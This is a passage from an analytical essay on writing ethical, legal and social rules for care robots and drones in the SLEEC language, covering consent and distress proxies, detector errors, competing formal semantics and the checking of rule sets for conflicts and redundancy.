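| Critical | High urgency | Give it and call support immediately | Do both within 1 minute |
| Critical | Medium urgency | Wait 2 hours, then do both | Do both within 1 minute |
| Critical | Low urgency | Wait 2 hours, then do both | Do both at any time within 2 hours |
| Not critical | Fewer than 10 refusals | Do not give it; count the refusal | Count the refusal |
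| Not critical | 10 refusals | Call support and reset the count | Call support and reset the count |

The SLEEC exception applies when `urgency < medium`, meaning only when urgency is low, so a user with a moderately urgent prescription gets the one-minute rule. For non-critical medication, the SLEEC rule omits the instruction not to give it. A robot that counted the refusal and then gave the user the vitamin anyway would obey the rule. A team that included a legal scholar and two of the language's developers missed these errors, so even when a rule is readable, someone still needs to compare it line by line with what people agreed.

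The rule to give critical medication to someone who refuses it is also open to challenge. In English law, an adult with the mental capacity to decide can refuse treatment even if they will die without it, but the rule has no measure for capacity. It does not take into account why the user refused, either. Someone who had already injected their insulin could get a dangerous second dose within a minute.

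Townsend and colleagues present their example as a straightforward illustration and do not claim that its choices are morally right. They leave interviews with real stakeholders to future work, so the order of goals appears to be their own. They suggest that stakeholders use the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", choosing as if they did not know what position they would occupy. A nurse helping to write the medication rule would have to consider that they might be the patient. Townsend and colleagues cite experiments in which this exercise led people to reason more in terms of fairness.

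People can settle in advance only the conflicts they foresee. *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution* (2025) outlines how an agent might handle the rest during operation. The agent would recognise that a conflict is new, identify its type, look for further relevant information, compare possible actions, and carry one out while checking that it resolves the conflict. Such an agent might find out about the earlier insulin injection, but it would also be making the kind of choice that Townsend and colleagues want to leave to people.

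### Who decides for whom

One objection is that engineers decide what the robot can do before anyone else arrives, and so decide which norms the others can write about. Calinescu and colleagues reply that the process lets stakeholders return to the first stage and add or remove capabilities. For example, the team added ALMI's `humanAssents` capability for the sake of a norm. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* gives the example of a robot that assesses patients in a hospital emergency department, where stakeholders could ask for a way to delete a patient's data so that the robot complies with privacy law.

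This reply works best for small additions to software. A request to replace the cameras with less intrusive sensors would be much harder to meet late in a project. Stakeholders also need to know roughly what is technically possible before they can ask for it. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that non-technical people often propose requirements that nobody can build, while engineers overlook the finer points of the norms. They recommend training each group in the other's field, which would help professionals more than it would help someone who will just live with the robot.

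A second objection is that experts stand in for the people the rules affect. Getir Yaman and colleagues describe the users of their toolkit as six experts in philosophy, law, ethics and robotics, who worked on nine case studies. In *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models*, the non-technical stakeholders were co-authors, although the team kept those who developed the method apart from those who evaluated it. Townsend and colleagues at one point include patients among the stakeholders for the medication robot, but later list only doctors, nurses and carers.

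There are good reasons to involve experts. A lawyer knows about legal duties that most users have never heard of, and a nurse has seen patients refuse medication for many reasons. Some affected people, such as bystanders near a drone, cannot take part because nobody knows in advance who they will be. The veil of ignorance may make experts less likely to favour their own interests, but it does not give them the experience of depending on a robot to get dressed.

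Users also differ from one another. Kayal, Brinkman and colleagues studied conflicts over sharing one's location on social media, where one commitment might require sharing and another forbid it. Their model predicted which commitment a user would want to keep, based on how well each supported that user's values, such as privacy and safety. In a study with 396 people, including these values significantly improved the predictions. Location sharing is very different from home care, but the result suggests that a single ranking of values, however carefully experts choose it, will suit some users badly.

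SLEEC can allow for some of these differences. The dressing robot's rule on calling for support depends on whether the user has assented to such calls, so the same rule can treat two users differently. Assent in R3 also gives the person on the floor a say they did not have when the rule was written, but they can only answer the question the writers chose to ask. A user who wanted the robot to call a neighbour before emergency support would need someone to change the rule.

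## Turning consent, distress and privacy into conditions a machine can detect

Rule R3 forbids the care robot to call for help in the first four minutes after a fall unless the user assents. Assent is the rule's proxy for autonomy, and the measure `humanAssents` reduces it to true or false. The measure depends on a sensor reading, here the sound from a microphone, which software converts into words and then into one of the two values.

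Calinescu and colleagues call proxies "actionable placeholders", and a placeholder stands for a value only because people have agreed to treat it that way. The care robots' rules contain three chains that run from a value to a sensor reading:

| Value | Proxy | Measure | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The user agrees to a call | `humanAssents` | Recognised speech |
| Privacy | Nobody outside sees the user undressed | `userUnderDressed` | Camera images of clothing |
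| Avoiding harm | The user is not severely upset | `userDistressed` | Heart rate, facial expression, tone of voice |

Each link between respecting autonomy and detecting a "yes" can fail separately. A confused person may agree to a call without understanding the question, so the robot detects real agreement but does little to protect their autonomy. Someone may agree by nodding when the software detects only words. Or the microphone may pick up a "yes" from the television, which is the only one of these failures that a better microphone would fix.

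### The judgements inside the curtain rule

Without its deadlines, the dressing robot's curtain rule from Yaman and colleagues reads:

```
when CurtainOpenRqt then CurtainsOpened
unless userUnderDressed then RefuseRequest
unless userDistressed > medium then CurtainsOpened
```

A lawyer can follow this rule and debate whether distress should outweigh privacy. But the rule depends on the robot being able to detect who is underdressed and who is distressed, and someone has to define those terms.

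*Fuzzy Representation of Norms* works through both decisions for a version of this rule. To define "dressed", the user gives each kind of garment a score and sets a threshold. In the example, the threshold is 0.8, and a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, nightwear 0.8, a full dress 1, and socks or a hat 0.1. A shirt with trousers passes with 0.9, a nightgown passes with exactly 0.8, and trousers alone fail. Extra pairs of socks add nothing. People with different ideas of modesty can therefore set their own standards instead of having to accept a single definition from the manufacturer.

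It also hides decisions from people who read the rule. Suppose a user scores tops and trousers at 0.5 each. The paper's formula adds the two scores to get 1, so a person wearing both counts as dressed. Its step-by-step procedure counts each distinct score only once, so the total stays at 0.5 and the same person counts as undressed, even though the wording of the curtain rule hasn't changed.

Even a perfect clothing detector would be an imperfect guide to whether a user's privacy is at risk. A user in bed may be undressed but fully covered by a thick blanket, and a window that faces a blank wall exposes nobody. Using a camera to check whether someone is undressed also intrudes on their privacy, because the robot has to look at them.

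Making distress detectable takes more decisions. The paper's method estimates distress from age, blood pressure, body temperature and heart rate, each sorted into three levels. That makes 81 combinations, and somebody has to decide whether each one means low, medium or high distress. The paper gives only one of these rules, which rates an old person with high readings on all three vital signs as highly distressed. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate between 90 and 153 beats per minute is medium, and only a rate above 180 is fully high. By a common rule of thumb (220 minus age), 180 is also the maximum heart rate for a 40-year-old. A 40-year-old who was weeping with a pulse of 110 would register as medium on this indicator, while a fever could raise both pulse and temperature in a calm person.

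The software blends the results into a score from 0 to 1, and the robot opens the curtains for an undressed user if the score is above 0.6. The paper sets the threshold at 0.6 because "high" begins to outweigh "medium" there, given the curves that represent them. Nobody has asked users how upset they would have to be to prefer being seen undressed to having their request refused.

The paper argues for this method, which uses fuzzy logic, on the grounds that words like "distressed" come in degrees and true-or-false logic loses them. Degrees help when combining several weak signals, but the robot must still either open the curtains or leave them closed, so scores of 0.59 and 0.61 lead to opposite actions.

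People can even confuse whether distress should make a robot grant or refuse a request. In their written description of the robot's design, Yaman and colleagues say it refuses the request if the user is highly distressed, which is the reverse of the rule. Model checking showed that the design obeys the rule, so the mistake is probably in the description. A measure added to satisfy one norm can also introduce another. The York researchers noted in 2022 that using software that recognises emotions may create a legal duty to tell the user about it.

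### How detector errors add up

The sources for the curtain rule give no error rates for real detectors, so these figures are hypothetical. A user asks for the curtains to be opened 1,000 times. The user is undressed on 100 of those occasions and never highly distressed. The clothing detector is right 90% of the time, whether the user is dressed or not. The distress detector wrongly reports high distress 10% of the time, and the two detectors' errors are independent.

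Of the 100 requests made while the user is undressed, the clothing detector misses 10, and the robot opens the curtains. It catches the other 90, but the distress detector raises a false alarm in 9 of them, and the robot opens the curtains then too. Of the 900 requests made while the user is dressed, the clothing detector wrongly reports the user as undressed in 90. The robot refuses 81 of these and opens the curtains for the other 9, where a false distress alarm cancels the first mistake.

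| | User undressed (100) | User dressed (900) |
|---|---|---|
| Curtains opened | 19, all wrong | 819 |
| Request refused | 81 | 81, all wrong |

The robot gets one request in ten wrong, and half of its refusals are mistakes. It exposes the user on 19 of the 100 occasions when the rule should have prevented it. Nine of those exposures come from the exception for distress, although the user was not highly distressed in any of them. An exception for a rare condition can easily do more harm than good, because false alarms may outnumber the real cases.

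The robot obeyed the rule all 1,000 times, judged by its own measures. Yaman and colleagues also take the values of the measures as given when they check a design against a rule, so a design can pass and still expose people. In 2023 they planned to add probabilities to the language to represent this kind of uncertainty. Meanwhile, an engineer can make the clothing detector more cautious, which would reduce exposures but increase mistaken refusals. Stakeholders should decide how many mistaken refusals are acceptable to prevent one exposure, but they will probably see this choice only as a technical setting, if they see it at all.

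### Four hard cases for assent

The robot in the ALMI project serves people with mild cognitive impairment. Clinicians often use "assent" for the agreement of someone who may not be legally able to consent. In English law, that ability depends on whether the person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision. It can vary from one decision to another. `humanAssents` records only the person's answer. A man with dementia who has hit his head may say that he is fine because he has already forgotten the fall, and R3 then forbids the call just as it would if he had thought it over. The writers could add a measure for capacity, but capacity is hard for a doctor to assess, and a robot would need another proxy for it.

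Assent can also go out of date. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, describes consent as a temporary and specific change to the norms that govern what one person may do with something that belongs to another. On that view, a user who agreed last Tuesday to a support call about a stuck sleeve has not agreed to paramedics today. A true-or-false measure contains neither the date of the agreement nor what it covered. SLEEC can express some of this if the writers think to ask for it:

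```
measure assentToCall: scale(refused, unclear, given)
measure daysSinceAssent: numeric
```

A rule could ignore assent more than a week old and treat a mumbled reply differently from a refusal. The rule's writers would still have to decide how long assent remains valid.

Pressure is harder to represent. A son who dreads the fuss of an ambulance may tell his mother to say she is all right. The robot can also apply pressure, by asking "Shall I trouble the emergency services?" or by repeating the question until it gets a yes. R3 doesn't limit how often the robot may ask or what words it may use. An engineer could add a measure for whether anyone else is in the room, but this would be weak evidence of pressure because most relatives are there to help.

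Finally, the robot may mishear. It may take "no" for "yes" and send paramedics to the home of someone who did not want them, or take "yes" for "no", in which case R3 forbids a call that the person on the floor has just asked for. The second mistake is usually much worse, but a speech recogniser tuned to make the fewest mistakes overall would treat the two as equally bad. A team could have the robot repeat a "no" back and ask the user to confirm it, though this would use up some of the four minutes.

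### Consent lasts for days and control loops for fractions of a second

Calinescu and colleagues point out that a person's consent may need renewing only every few days or weeks, while a robot reads its sensors and makes decisions several times a second. A loop that runs ten times a second repeats about six million times a week. If the robot checked for consent in every cycle and one cycle in a million produced a false "no", it would wrongly conclude about six times a week that the user had not consented. If it stored one answer for the whole week, it would miss a change of mind.

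Each measure therefore needs its own schedule for being checked again. Whether someone is dressed can change in seconds, so a reading from an hour ago is useless, whereas permission to contact a support team may reasonably last for weeks. Withdrawing consent also needs different treatment from giving it, because a withdrawal has to take effect at once. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) requires a dressing robot to adapt in real time when the user tells it to pause, slow down or abort.

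Those three commands have different implications for consent. Someone who says "stop" with an arm halfway into a sleeve may be in pain, want a rest, or no longer want the robot's help. The robot should halt in every case, but only the last withdraws consent to be dressed. If it treated every "stop" as a withdrawal, it would leave people half dressed when they only wanted a rest. The same researchers watched an occupational therapist pull a sleeve over a participant's arm in 28 trials, and concluded that a robot should let users resume dressing where possible.

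Yaman and colleagues define a measure as a query that always gets a response. This works for a thermometer, but someone who has just fallen may need half a minute to answer a question. If the rule reads `humanAssents` at the moment of the fall, the robot has not yet asked, so the value has to come from an earlier conversation or a default setting.

Writing long periods into the rules is possible but awkward. The York tool converts all times to seconds, so a seven-day limit becomes 604,800 seconds, and long deadlines can make the checks impractically slow. Engineers are more likely to keep the record of consent in a separate component and have the rule use the latest value. Ordinary program code, which the lawyer cannot read, then determines when consent expires and what it covers.

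### Can norms be written as rules at all?

Better measures would fix many of these problems, but some philosophers have argued that no set of rules could capture a norm completely. Applied to robots, the argument has four premises:

1. The general words in a rule have borderline cases that the words do not settle.
2. Nobody can list all the exceptions to a moral rule.
3. The robot will meet circumstances that the writers did not foresee.
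4. The robot has only the rules and its measures to go on.

It follows that a robot which obeys its rules will sometimes do what the people who wrote them would reject.

The point about borderline cases comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who called it the "open texture" of legal language in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers an electric toy car. The people who made the rule had not considered toys, so someone has to decide, when the case arises, whether children's pleasure matters more than quiet. A measure like `userUnderDressed` always has a value, so it settles every borderline case beforehand, including ones that nobody has pictured, which Hart warned against. For example, a nightgown with a score of 0.8 counts as dressed even if it is transparent.

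Ethicists call the premise about exceptions the uncodifiability thesis. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argued that however carefully someone wrote down their moral outlook as rules, applying them mechanically would seem wrong to that same person in some cases, even if they had not changed their mind. In one of his examples, a kind person pays attention to other people's feelings but also has to notice when someone's rights matter more, so no rule about feelings alone could produce kind behaviour. McDowell concluded that a good person relies on a trained sensitivity to what a situation requires, and that this sensitivity cannot be reduced to a formula.

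Critics reply that this depends on his picture of virtue. W. D. Ross, whose list of duties the York method starts from, treated each duty as a separate reason that always counts for something, and such reasons look easier to write down. Furlan's *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* (2024) defends the thesis and points out that duties conflict, and that Ross left it to good judgement to decide which should prevail in each case. The bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress later tried to prevent most conflicts by making their principles more specific, and balanced the principles against each other in the rest. SLEEC's writers also make principles more specific, using "unless", but a robot with only SLEEC rules cannot weigh up an unexpected case, as a doctor who follows Beauchamp and Childress still can at the bedside.

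Alan Turing's remark that no set of rules covers every circumstance supports the premise about unforeseen cases. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he imagined a driver who stops at red lights and goes at green ones, then meets a faulty set showing both. Stopping may seem safest, but it could cause some difficulty later. Turing did not think this showed any limit on machines. He distinguished rules of conduct, which people can consciously follow, from the laws that govern how a body or a machine behaves. The argument here is also about written rules, and does not rule out a machine behaving well in some other way.

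Supporters of SLEEC can answer that the list of exceptions need never be complete, because writers can keep improving it by adding a defeater whenever they discover a case they missed. But the robot always runs on the current version, and a user may discover a missing case before the writers do. Townsend and colleagues accept that their method cannot guarantee that writers will find every defeater. A new exception may also need a sensor that the robot does not have.

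Another answer is that a dressing robot does not need a complete morality. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* says that SLEEC rules cover how a system responds to particular conditions and do not set its overall goals. A smaller task means fewer surprises, which weakens the premise about unforeseen circumstances but does not remove it, because unexpected things can still happen in a home. An undressed user might want the curtains open to signal to a neighbour for help, and could be calm enough about it for the robot to refuse. Still, the argument from unforeseen circumstances shows only that such cases will occur, and they may be rare. In the hypothetical example above, ordinary detector errors spoiled a tenth of all requests with no unforeseen circumstances.

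A team can accept all four premises and still take Calinescu and colleagues' option of cancelling the project, because nobody has to use the resulting machine. That is a good answer when the team knows that its rules are inadequate, for example because no available sensor can detect distress reliably. It does not protect against exceptions that nobody has thought of, since a team unaware of a gap has no reason to cancel.

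The robot could also hand difficult cases to a person instead of relying only on its rules. The dressing robot has a remote support team for this purpose. But it must first detect that a case is difficult, using the same measures, and its rules require the user's assent to call support after a fall or a failed attempt at dressing.

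## What a rule means exactly

Rule2, the version of the camera rule with a deadline, is ambiguous even if the drone's sensors never make a mistake. It requires an alarm within two seconds of a start. If the operator starts the camera near a bystander, stops it, and starts it again a second later, the rule's English-looking text doesn't specify whether one alarm is enough for both starts. A lawyer and an engineer could approve the rule with different answers in mind. A checking program can implement only one answer, which its programmer will choose by accident unless someone chooses it deliberately.

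A formal semantics settles such questions in advance by defining which runs obey a rule. SLEEC has at least four semantics. The York group translates rules into a process algebra, the Toronto group defines them as conditions on traces, and Troquard and colleagues turn them into classical logic. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* adds a version in fuzzy logic, in which a condition can be partly true. The other three treat every condition as either true or false, but they differ on what some ordinary rules mean.

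### Rules as processes in tock-CSP

CSP (communicating sequential processes) is a notation from the 1970s for describing which events can happen and in what order. Small descriptions, called processes, combine into larger ones. The variant tock-CSP adds a `tock` event that marks the passing of one unit of time. In the York tool a tock is one second, so "two seconds later" means "after two tocks".

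Yaman and colleagues translate each rule into a process. A run obeys the rule if the process could produce the same events in the same order, with the same tocks between them. With shortened names, Rule2 becomes:

```
Rule2      = Trigger ; Monitoring ; Rule2

Trigger    = CameraStart → Check
             □ SoundAlarm → Trigger

Check      = 0 ◀ (personNearby?v →
                  if v then Skip else Trigger)

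Monitoring = 2 ◀ (SoundAlarm → Skip)
```

The semicolons in the first line mean "and then". The process waits for the trigger, monitors the response and starts again.

`Trigger` offers a choice, written `□`. If the camera starts, the process goes on to `Check`. If the alarm sounds first, the process goes back to waiting, so the drone can sound its alarm at other times.

`Check` reads `personNearby` and stores the value as `v`. The `0 ◀` in front allows no tocks before the reading, so the reading happens at the moment the camera starts. If somebody is there, `Skip` ends this stage and `Monitoring` begins. Otherwise the process returns to `Trigger`.

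`Monitoring` allows at most two tocks between the camera and the alarm, so a run with one tock obeys the rule and a run with three breaks it.

Counting tocks rounds the time. If the camera starts just after one tock and the alarm sounds just before the third tock that follows, only two tocks separate them, although nearly three seconds have passed. Yaman and colleagues mention that the unit could instead be as short as a millisecond, or be the longest period that divides every time limit in the rules. If one limit were a minute and the rest were whole minutes, the second option would make a tock one minute long, and the one-minute deadline could allow almost two minutes.

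The other kinds of response have short translations too:

| Response in SLEEC | Process | What can happen |
|---|---|---|
| `SoundAlarm` | `SoundAlarm → Skip` | Any number of tocks may pass before the alarm |
| `SoundAlarm within 2 seconds otherwise GoHome` | `(SoundAlarm → Skip) △₂ (GoHome → Skip)` | After two tocks without an alarm, the process accepts only `GoHome` |
| `not GoHome within 5 minutes` | `Wait(300)` | 300 tocks pass, with none of the rule's events among them |

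For a rule with defeaters, the process reads every measure that the defeaters use before any time passes, and then selects a response. The core of Rule4, which has exceptions for people nearby and for heat, looks like this:

```
if temperature > 35 then Skip
else if personNearby then (GoHome → Skip)
else (SoundAlarm → Skip)
```

The experts who helped design SLEEC disliked writing rules as if-then-else, but the tool translates their `unless` clauses into that form, with the exceptions in reverse order. When heat cancels Rule4, `Skip` ends the monitoring at once. In their 2023 version, Yaman and colleagues instead used a longer process that kept accepting all of Rule4's events until the camera started again. The two versions allow the same runs for Rule4.

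The York group chose tock-CSP because it can be used both to compare rules with each other and to check a machine's design against them. They think first-order logic would have supported only the comparison, and temporal logic only the check. The translation is done by about 700 lines of code, and each function in the published definition has a matching function in the code, so the tool probably follows the definition. It is harder to establish that the definition matches what the experts meant, and the group relies on worked examples for that.

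### Rules as conditions on traces

Feng and colleagues first remove the defeaters, which are the `unless` clauses. For each one, they add to the original response the condition that the exception is false, and to the replacement, if there is one, the condition that the exception is true. When several exceptions follow one another, the last takes priority, as in the York semantics. The result is the normalised form, in which every rule has a trigger, a condition and a chain of obligations joined by `otherwise`.

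Suppose that, in the trace of one run, a rule's trigger happens at time *d*, its condition holds, and the response has a time limit *t*. The definitions are then:

- A trace fulfils `e within t` if event *e* happens at some moment from *d* to *d* + *t*, including both ends. It violates the obligation at *d* + *t* if *e* has not happened by then.
- A trace fulfils `not e within t` if *e* happens at no moment in that interval. It violates the obligation the first time *e* happens.
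- A fallback comes into force at the moment when the trace violates the obligation before it, and any condition in the fallback takes its value from that later moment.

The dressing robot's rule about abandoned attempts gives the user two minutes to agree to try again. If the user doesn't agree, the fallback is to call support, but only with the user's assent. Only the assent in force at the end of the two minutes counts, so the user can give or withdraw it before then. The York semantics has the same effect, because its process reads the measure only when the fallback begins.

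Here are two traces for the rule `when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`, with times in minutes:

| Trace | First moment | Second moment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Time 1: `OpenCurtainRequest`, `underDressed` false | Time 3: `OpenCurtain` | Obeys |
| B | Time 1: `OpenCurtainRequest`, `underDressed` false | Time 31: no event | Violates |

In both traces, the request at minute 1 triggers the rule because the user is dressed. The robot has from minute 1 to minute 31 to open the curtains. In trace A, it opens them at minute 3, within the interval. In trace B, it has not opened them by minute 31 and violates the obligation at that moment.

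A trace that stops straight after the request does not obey the rule either, because it never contains the response. That result would be unfair to a robot whose log ends five minutes after a request, so Feng and colleagues define a second, bounded semantics for checking only whether a trace has broken a rule so far.

The definitions are also difficult to apply to real logs, because a fallback needs a recorded moment exactly at the missed deadline. If a drone must sound an alarm by 2 seconds and its log has entries at 0 and 3 seconds but none at 2, the missed alarm does not count as a violation at any moment, and flying home at 3 seconds cannot count as the fallback. A program that constructs its own traces can add an empty moment at the deadline, but a real log may need one added before the definitions are applied.

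To search for traces automatically, the Toronto group encodes rules in FOL*, a first-order logic whose variables stand for records with named attributes. Each event becomes a record with a time. The values of all the measures at one moment form another record. With simplified names, the curtain rule becomes:

```
∀ r : OpenCurtainRequest   ∃ m : Measures
   m.time = r.time  ∧
   (¬ m.underDressed  ⇒
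      ∃ c : OpenCurtain   r.time ≤ c.time ≤ r.time + 30)
```

In words, every request *r* has a record *m* of the measures at the same time, and if *m* shows that the user is not underdressed, there is an opening *c* no more than 30 minutes after *r*. An extra statement, the same for all rules, prevents two different records of the measures at one time. The formula follows the general translation in Feng and colleagues' appendix. Their worked example for the same rule puts the existence of *m* in the "if" part, so a solver could satisfy the rule by leaving out the record.

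Feng and colleagues prove that the formulas for a set of rules have a solution exactly when some trace obeys all the rules. The proof turns each moment of a trace into records and then records back into moments. It covers only the step from normalised rules to FOL* and does not show that the result agrees with tock-CSP.

FOL* represents the 30 minutes as a number in an inequality, while tock-CSP represents them as 1,800 separate tocks, which helps to explain why longer deadlines slowed the York group's checks so much. FOL* also doesn't need the fixed range that a model checker needs for a measure such as temperature.

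### Rules as statements in classical logic

Troquard and colleagues start from rules in structured English and leave out time. Their version of the rules determines what the robot must do now, given what it senses now, and a separate planning program then has to get it done.

Following the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, they define "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". They reject the reading "A or B, but not both" for the reason shown by their example about Ana in Rome. Their definition makes "unless" equivalent to an ordinary "or", so A and B can be swapped, with odd results. "The robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" becomes equivalent to "the user is undressed unless the robot opens the curtains". The symmetry disappears in a full SLEEC exception, "A unless B, in which case C", because that adds "if B, then C".

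For the curtain rule, they use *a* for "the user asks", *d* for "the user is dressed" and *h* for "the user is highly distressed". Three more letters stand for duties: *o* to open the curtains, *n* not to open them, and *s* to explain why. The rule becomes three statements, all of which must hold:

```
a ∧ d       → o
a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s
a ∧ ¬d ∧ h  → o
```

Under the first line, the robot has a duty to open the curtains if a dressed user asks. Under the second, it has duties to refuse and explain if an undressed and calm user asks. Because *o* and *n* are separate letters, the logic allows both to be true at once. If two rules gave the robot both duties, a solver would find no contradiction until someone added a statement that the duties exclude each other.

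The number of conditions in the translation grows with the square of the number of exceptions. The curtain rule has two exceptions, and its three lines contain eight conditions. By the same pattern, a rule with ten exceptions would need 76 conditions.

Troquard and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of rules entails a given duty is coNP-complete. A single situation in which the rules hold but the duty does not is enough to show that the duty does not follow, and a program can check such a situation quickly. Showing that the duty does follow means ruling out every such situation, and no known method is fast in all cases.

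The proof shows that even very simple rules can encode 3SAT, the famously hard problem of deciding whether a list of clauses of the form "*x* or *y* or *z*" can all be true together. Each clause has the same meaning as the rule "if not *x* then *z*, unless *y*", so a general method for reasoning about SLEEC rules would also have to solve 3SAT. Reasoning about the rules becomes easy if every condition is negative, such as "the user is not dressed", and every duty is positive, such as "call support", but few real rule sets would fit that restriction.

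The result matters more when designing rules than when running them. A robot that already knows the value of every measure can work through its rules one by one. A lawyer's question about whether the rules *always* require a call for help after a fall covers every combination of values, and 20 true-or-false measures have more than a million combinations. Solvers can often avoid trying them all, and SLEEC rule sets usually contain only tens of rules, so the worst case may seldom arise.

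Turning the logic into a working program can change the rule's meaning again. Troquard and colleagues also write the curtain rule in Prolog, a programming language that treats anything it cannot prove as false. Suppose the clothing and distress detectors both fail, and the robot's only input is the user's request. In classical logic, the rule then requires neither opening the curtains nor refusing. The Prolog program instead infers that the user is undressed and calm, so the robot refuses and tells the user that they are undressed. The York and Toronto versions avoid this problem by assuming that every measure always has a value, but a broken detector would not provide one.

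### Where the three versions disagree

| Question | tock-CSP | Traces | Classical logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon must a response without a deadline come? | At any time | At the same moment as the trigger | No account of time |
| Can the trigger happen again before the response? | No | Yes, and one response can serve for both | No account of time |
| Can an event in a fallback happen early? | No | Yes, but it does not count as the fallback | No account of time |
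| Which exception applies if several conditions are true? | The last one | The last one | The last one before any false condition |

The interpretation of a missing deadline can change which rule is redundant. The drone's sample rules include the camera rule twice, without a deadline as Rule1 and with a two-second deadline as Rule2. In the York semantics, Rule2 makes Rule1 redundant. In the Toronto semantics, Rule1 requires the alarm at the moment the camera starts, so it is stricter and makes Rule2 redundant. A lawyer who agreed to delete "the redundant rule" would therefore be left with a two-second limit under the York semantics and an instant alarm under the Toronto semantics.

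Feng and colleagues mention only in passing that a missing time limit means zero, but one of their examples depends on it. One rule requires a robot to signal that it will open the curtains when a dressed user asks, with no time limit given. Another requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. They conclude that these two rules make the 30-minute curtain rule redundant. That is correct only if the robot signals promptly. If it could signal an hour after the request, it could open the curtains more than an hour after the request.

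The two semantics also give different results when the camera is restarted. Suppose the camera starts at 0 seconds and again at 1 second, both times with a person nearby, and the alarm sounds at 2 seconds. In the trace semantics, each start creates its own obligation, with one interval from 0 to 2 and another from 1 to 3, and the single alarm fulfils both. In tock-CSP, `Monitoring` accepts only the alarm, so the second start is a breach. The tock-CSP reading therefore also limits how quickly the operator may press a button, although the rule was meant to govern the drone.

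Prohibitions have a similar side effect. Rule3 forbids the drone from going home for five minutes after an alarm, but its process, `Wait(300)`, also rules out a second alarm during that time. If the operator restarts the camera near a person a minute after the alarm, Rule2 requires another alarm, which Rule3 forbids. A reader of "not GoHome within 5 minutes" would not expect this. The York tool may be more lenient than the published definitions, since it checked a drone design against a slightly modified Rule3 and passed it, although the design appears to repeat its alarm every second.

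Events that a rule mentions but does not yet require cause the most worrying disagreement. While the dressing robot waits two minutes for agreement to try again, the tock-CSP process accepts only that agreement, so calling support during the wait breaks the rule even though its text does not prohibit it. Yaman and colleagues' tool reported this as a fault in a design for the robot. The design engineer had followed a separate requirement to call support within one minute if the user fell and had assented to calls. In the run the tool found, the user falls and the robot then abandons an attempt at dressing, so the robot calls support sooner than the dressing rule allows.

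The researchers consulted a domain expert, who agreed that the design should allow more than one minute. This was an exercise with a model, so no real user had to wait. Still, the experts had written the dressing rule to ensure that somebody eventually calls for help, and its formal meaning became a reason to delay help for a person on the floor.

The trace semantics permits the early call but does not count it as the fallback. If two minutes pass without an agreement and the user still assents, the robot must call at exactly that moment, because the fallback has no deadline of its own. It must do so even if it already called 30 seconds earlier. Most people would probably read the rule as allowing an early call and not requiring a second one, but neither semantics matches that reading.

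A lawyer who has approved the text has therefore not yet approved one specific meaning. The process that Calinescu and colleagues describe lists both the York and the Toronto analyses as ways to check the same rules, so a team could apply two meanings to one document without noticing. Explicit deadlines and brackets remove some disagreements, but not those about repeated triggers or early responses. For these, the lawyer could ask to approve short example runs along with the rules, each marked as allowed or forbidden. The examples could include a restarted camera and an early call for support. The engineers could then run every tool on the examples before relying on its results.

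## Conflicts, redundancies and gaps in a set of rules

A lawyer can agree with every rule in a set that no robot could follow as a whole. Different people write the rules for different reasons, and some problems appear only when two rules apply within the same few minutes. Feng and colleagues define five kinds of fault and a way to search for each.

### Five faults

L(R) is the set of all traces that obey every rule in a rule set R. Adding a rule to R either shrinks L(R) or leaves it unchanged.

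Most of the definitions also need facts, which state that an event happens. For example, `exists UserFallen and not humanAssents` is true of any trace in which somebody falls and does not assent to a call. Stakeholders use facts to write down concerns, which are harms the rules should prevent, and purposes, which are things the machine must still be able to do. L(F) is the set of traces in which the fact F is true.

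| Fault | Definition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | L(R) ∩ L(trigger of *r*) = ∅ | No run can trigger rule *r* and obey all the rules |
| Redundancy | L(R without *r*) ∩ L(breach of *r*) = ∅ | Every run that obeys the other rules also obeys *r* |
| Over-restrictiveness | L(R) ∩ L(purpose) = ∅ | No run can fulfil the purpose and obey all the rules |
| Insufficiency | L(R) ∩ L(concern) ≠ ∅ | Some run obeys all the rules, and the harm still happens |
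| Situational conflict | Some opening of a run triggers *r* and breaks no rule, but none of its continuations is in L(R) | The rules can lead the machine into a dead end |

The dressing robot's two curtain rules, with their 30-minute deadline and 40-minute prohibition, are a vacuous conflict.

Suppose one rule requires a call to support within 10 minutes of any fall, and another requires a call within 20 minutes if the user is alone. The second rule is redundant, because a robot that meets the 10-minute deadline also meets the 20-minute one. Yaman and colleagues point out that a redundant rule may help people see what the other rules imply. It becomes a problem when somebody changes one deadline and forgets the other.

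Rules that are reasonable individually can also be too strict together. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a user's fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call, so it must leave within 25 minutes of the fall. If one of its purposes is to stay with the user for 30 minutes after a fall, the two rules together make that impossible, although either alone would allow it.

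The rules for the ALMI home-care robot include an example of insufficiency. The University of Toronto's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)* contains the full set, with the changes stakeholders made after checking them. One rule gave the robot five minutes to call the emergency services after a smoke alarm, but the stakeholders were concerned about an alarm with no call in the first two minutes. A robot that called after four minutes would obey the rule without preventing the harm that worried them.

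This check depends on how well people write the concerns. Feng and colleagues give an example of a privacy concern in which a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened, which threatens nobody's privacy. Later in the paper, they use the same case as an example of desirable behaviour.

### Searching for a trace

A satisfiability checker can detect all these faults, except situational conflicts, by determining whether a set of traces is empty. To test whether a rule is redundant, for example, the Toronto program looks for a trace in which the robot breaks that rule but obeys all the others. If the program proves that no such trace exists, the rule is redundant.

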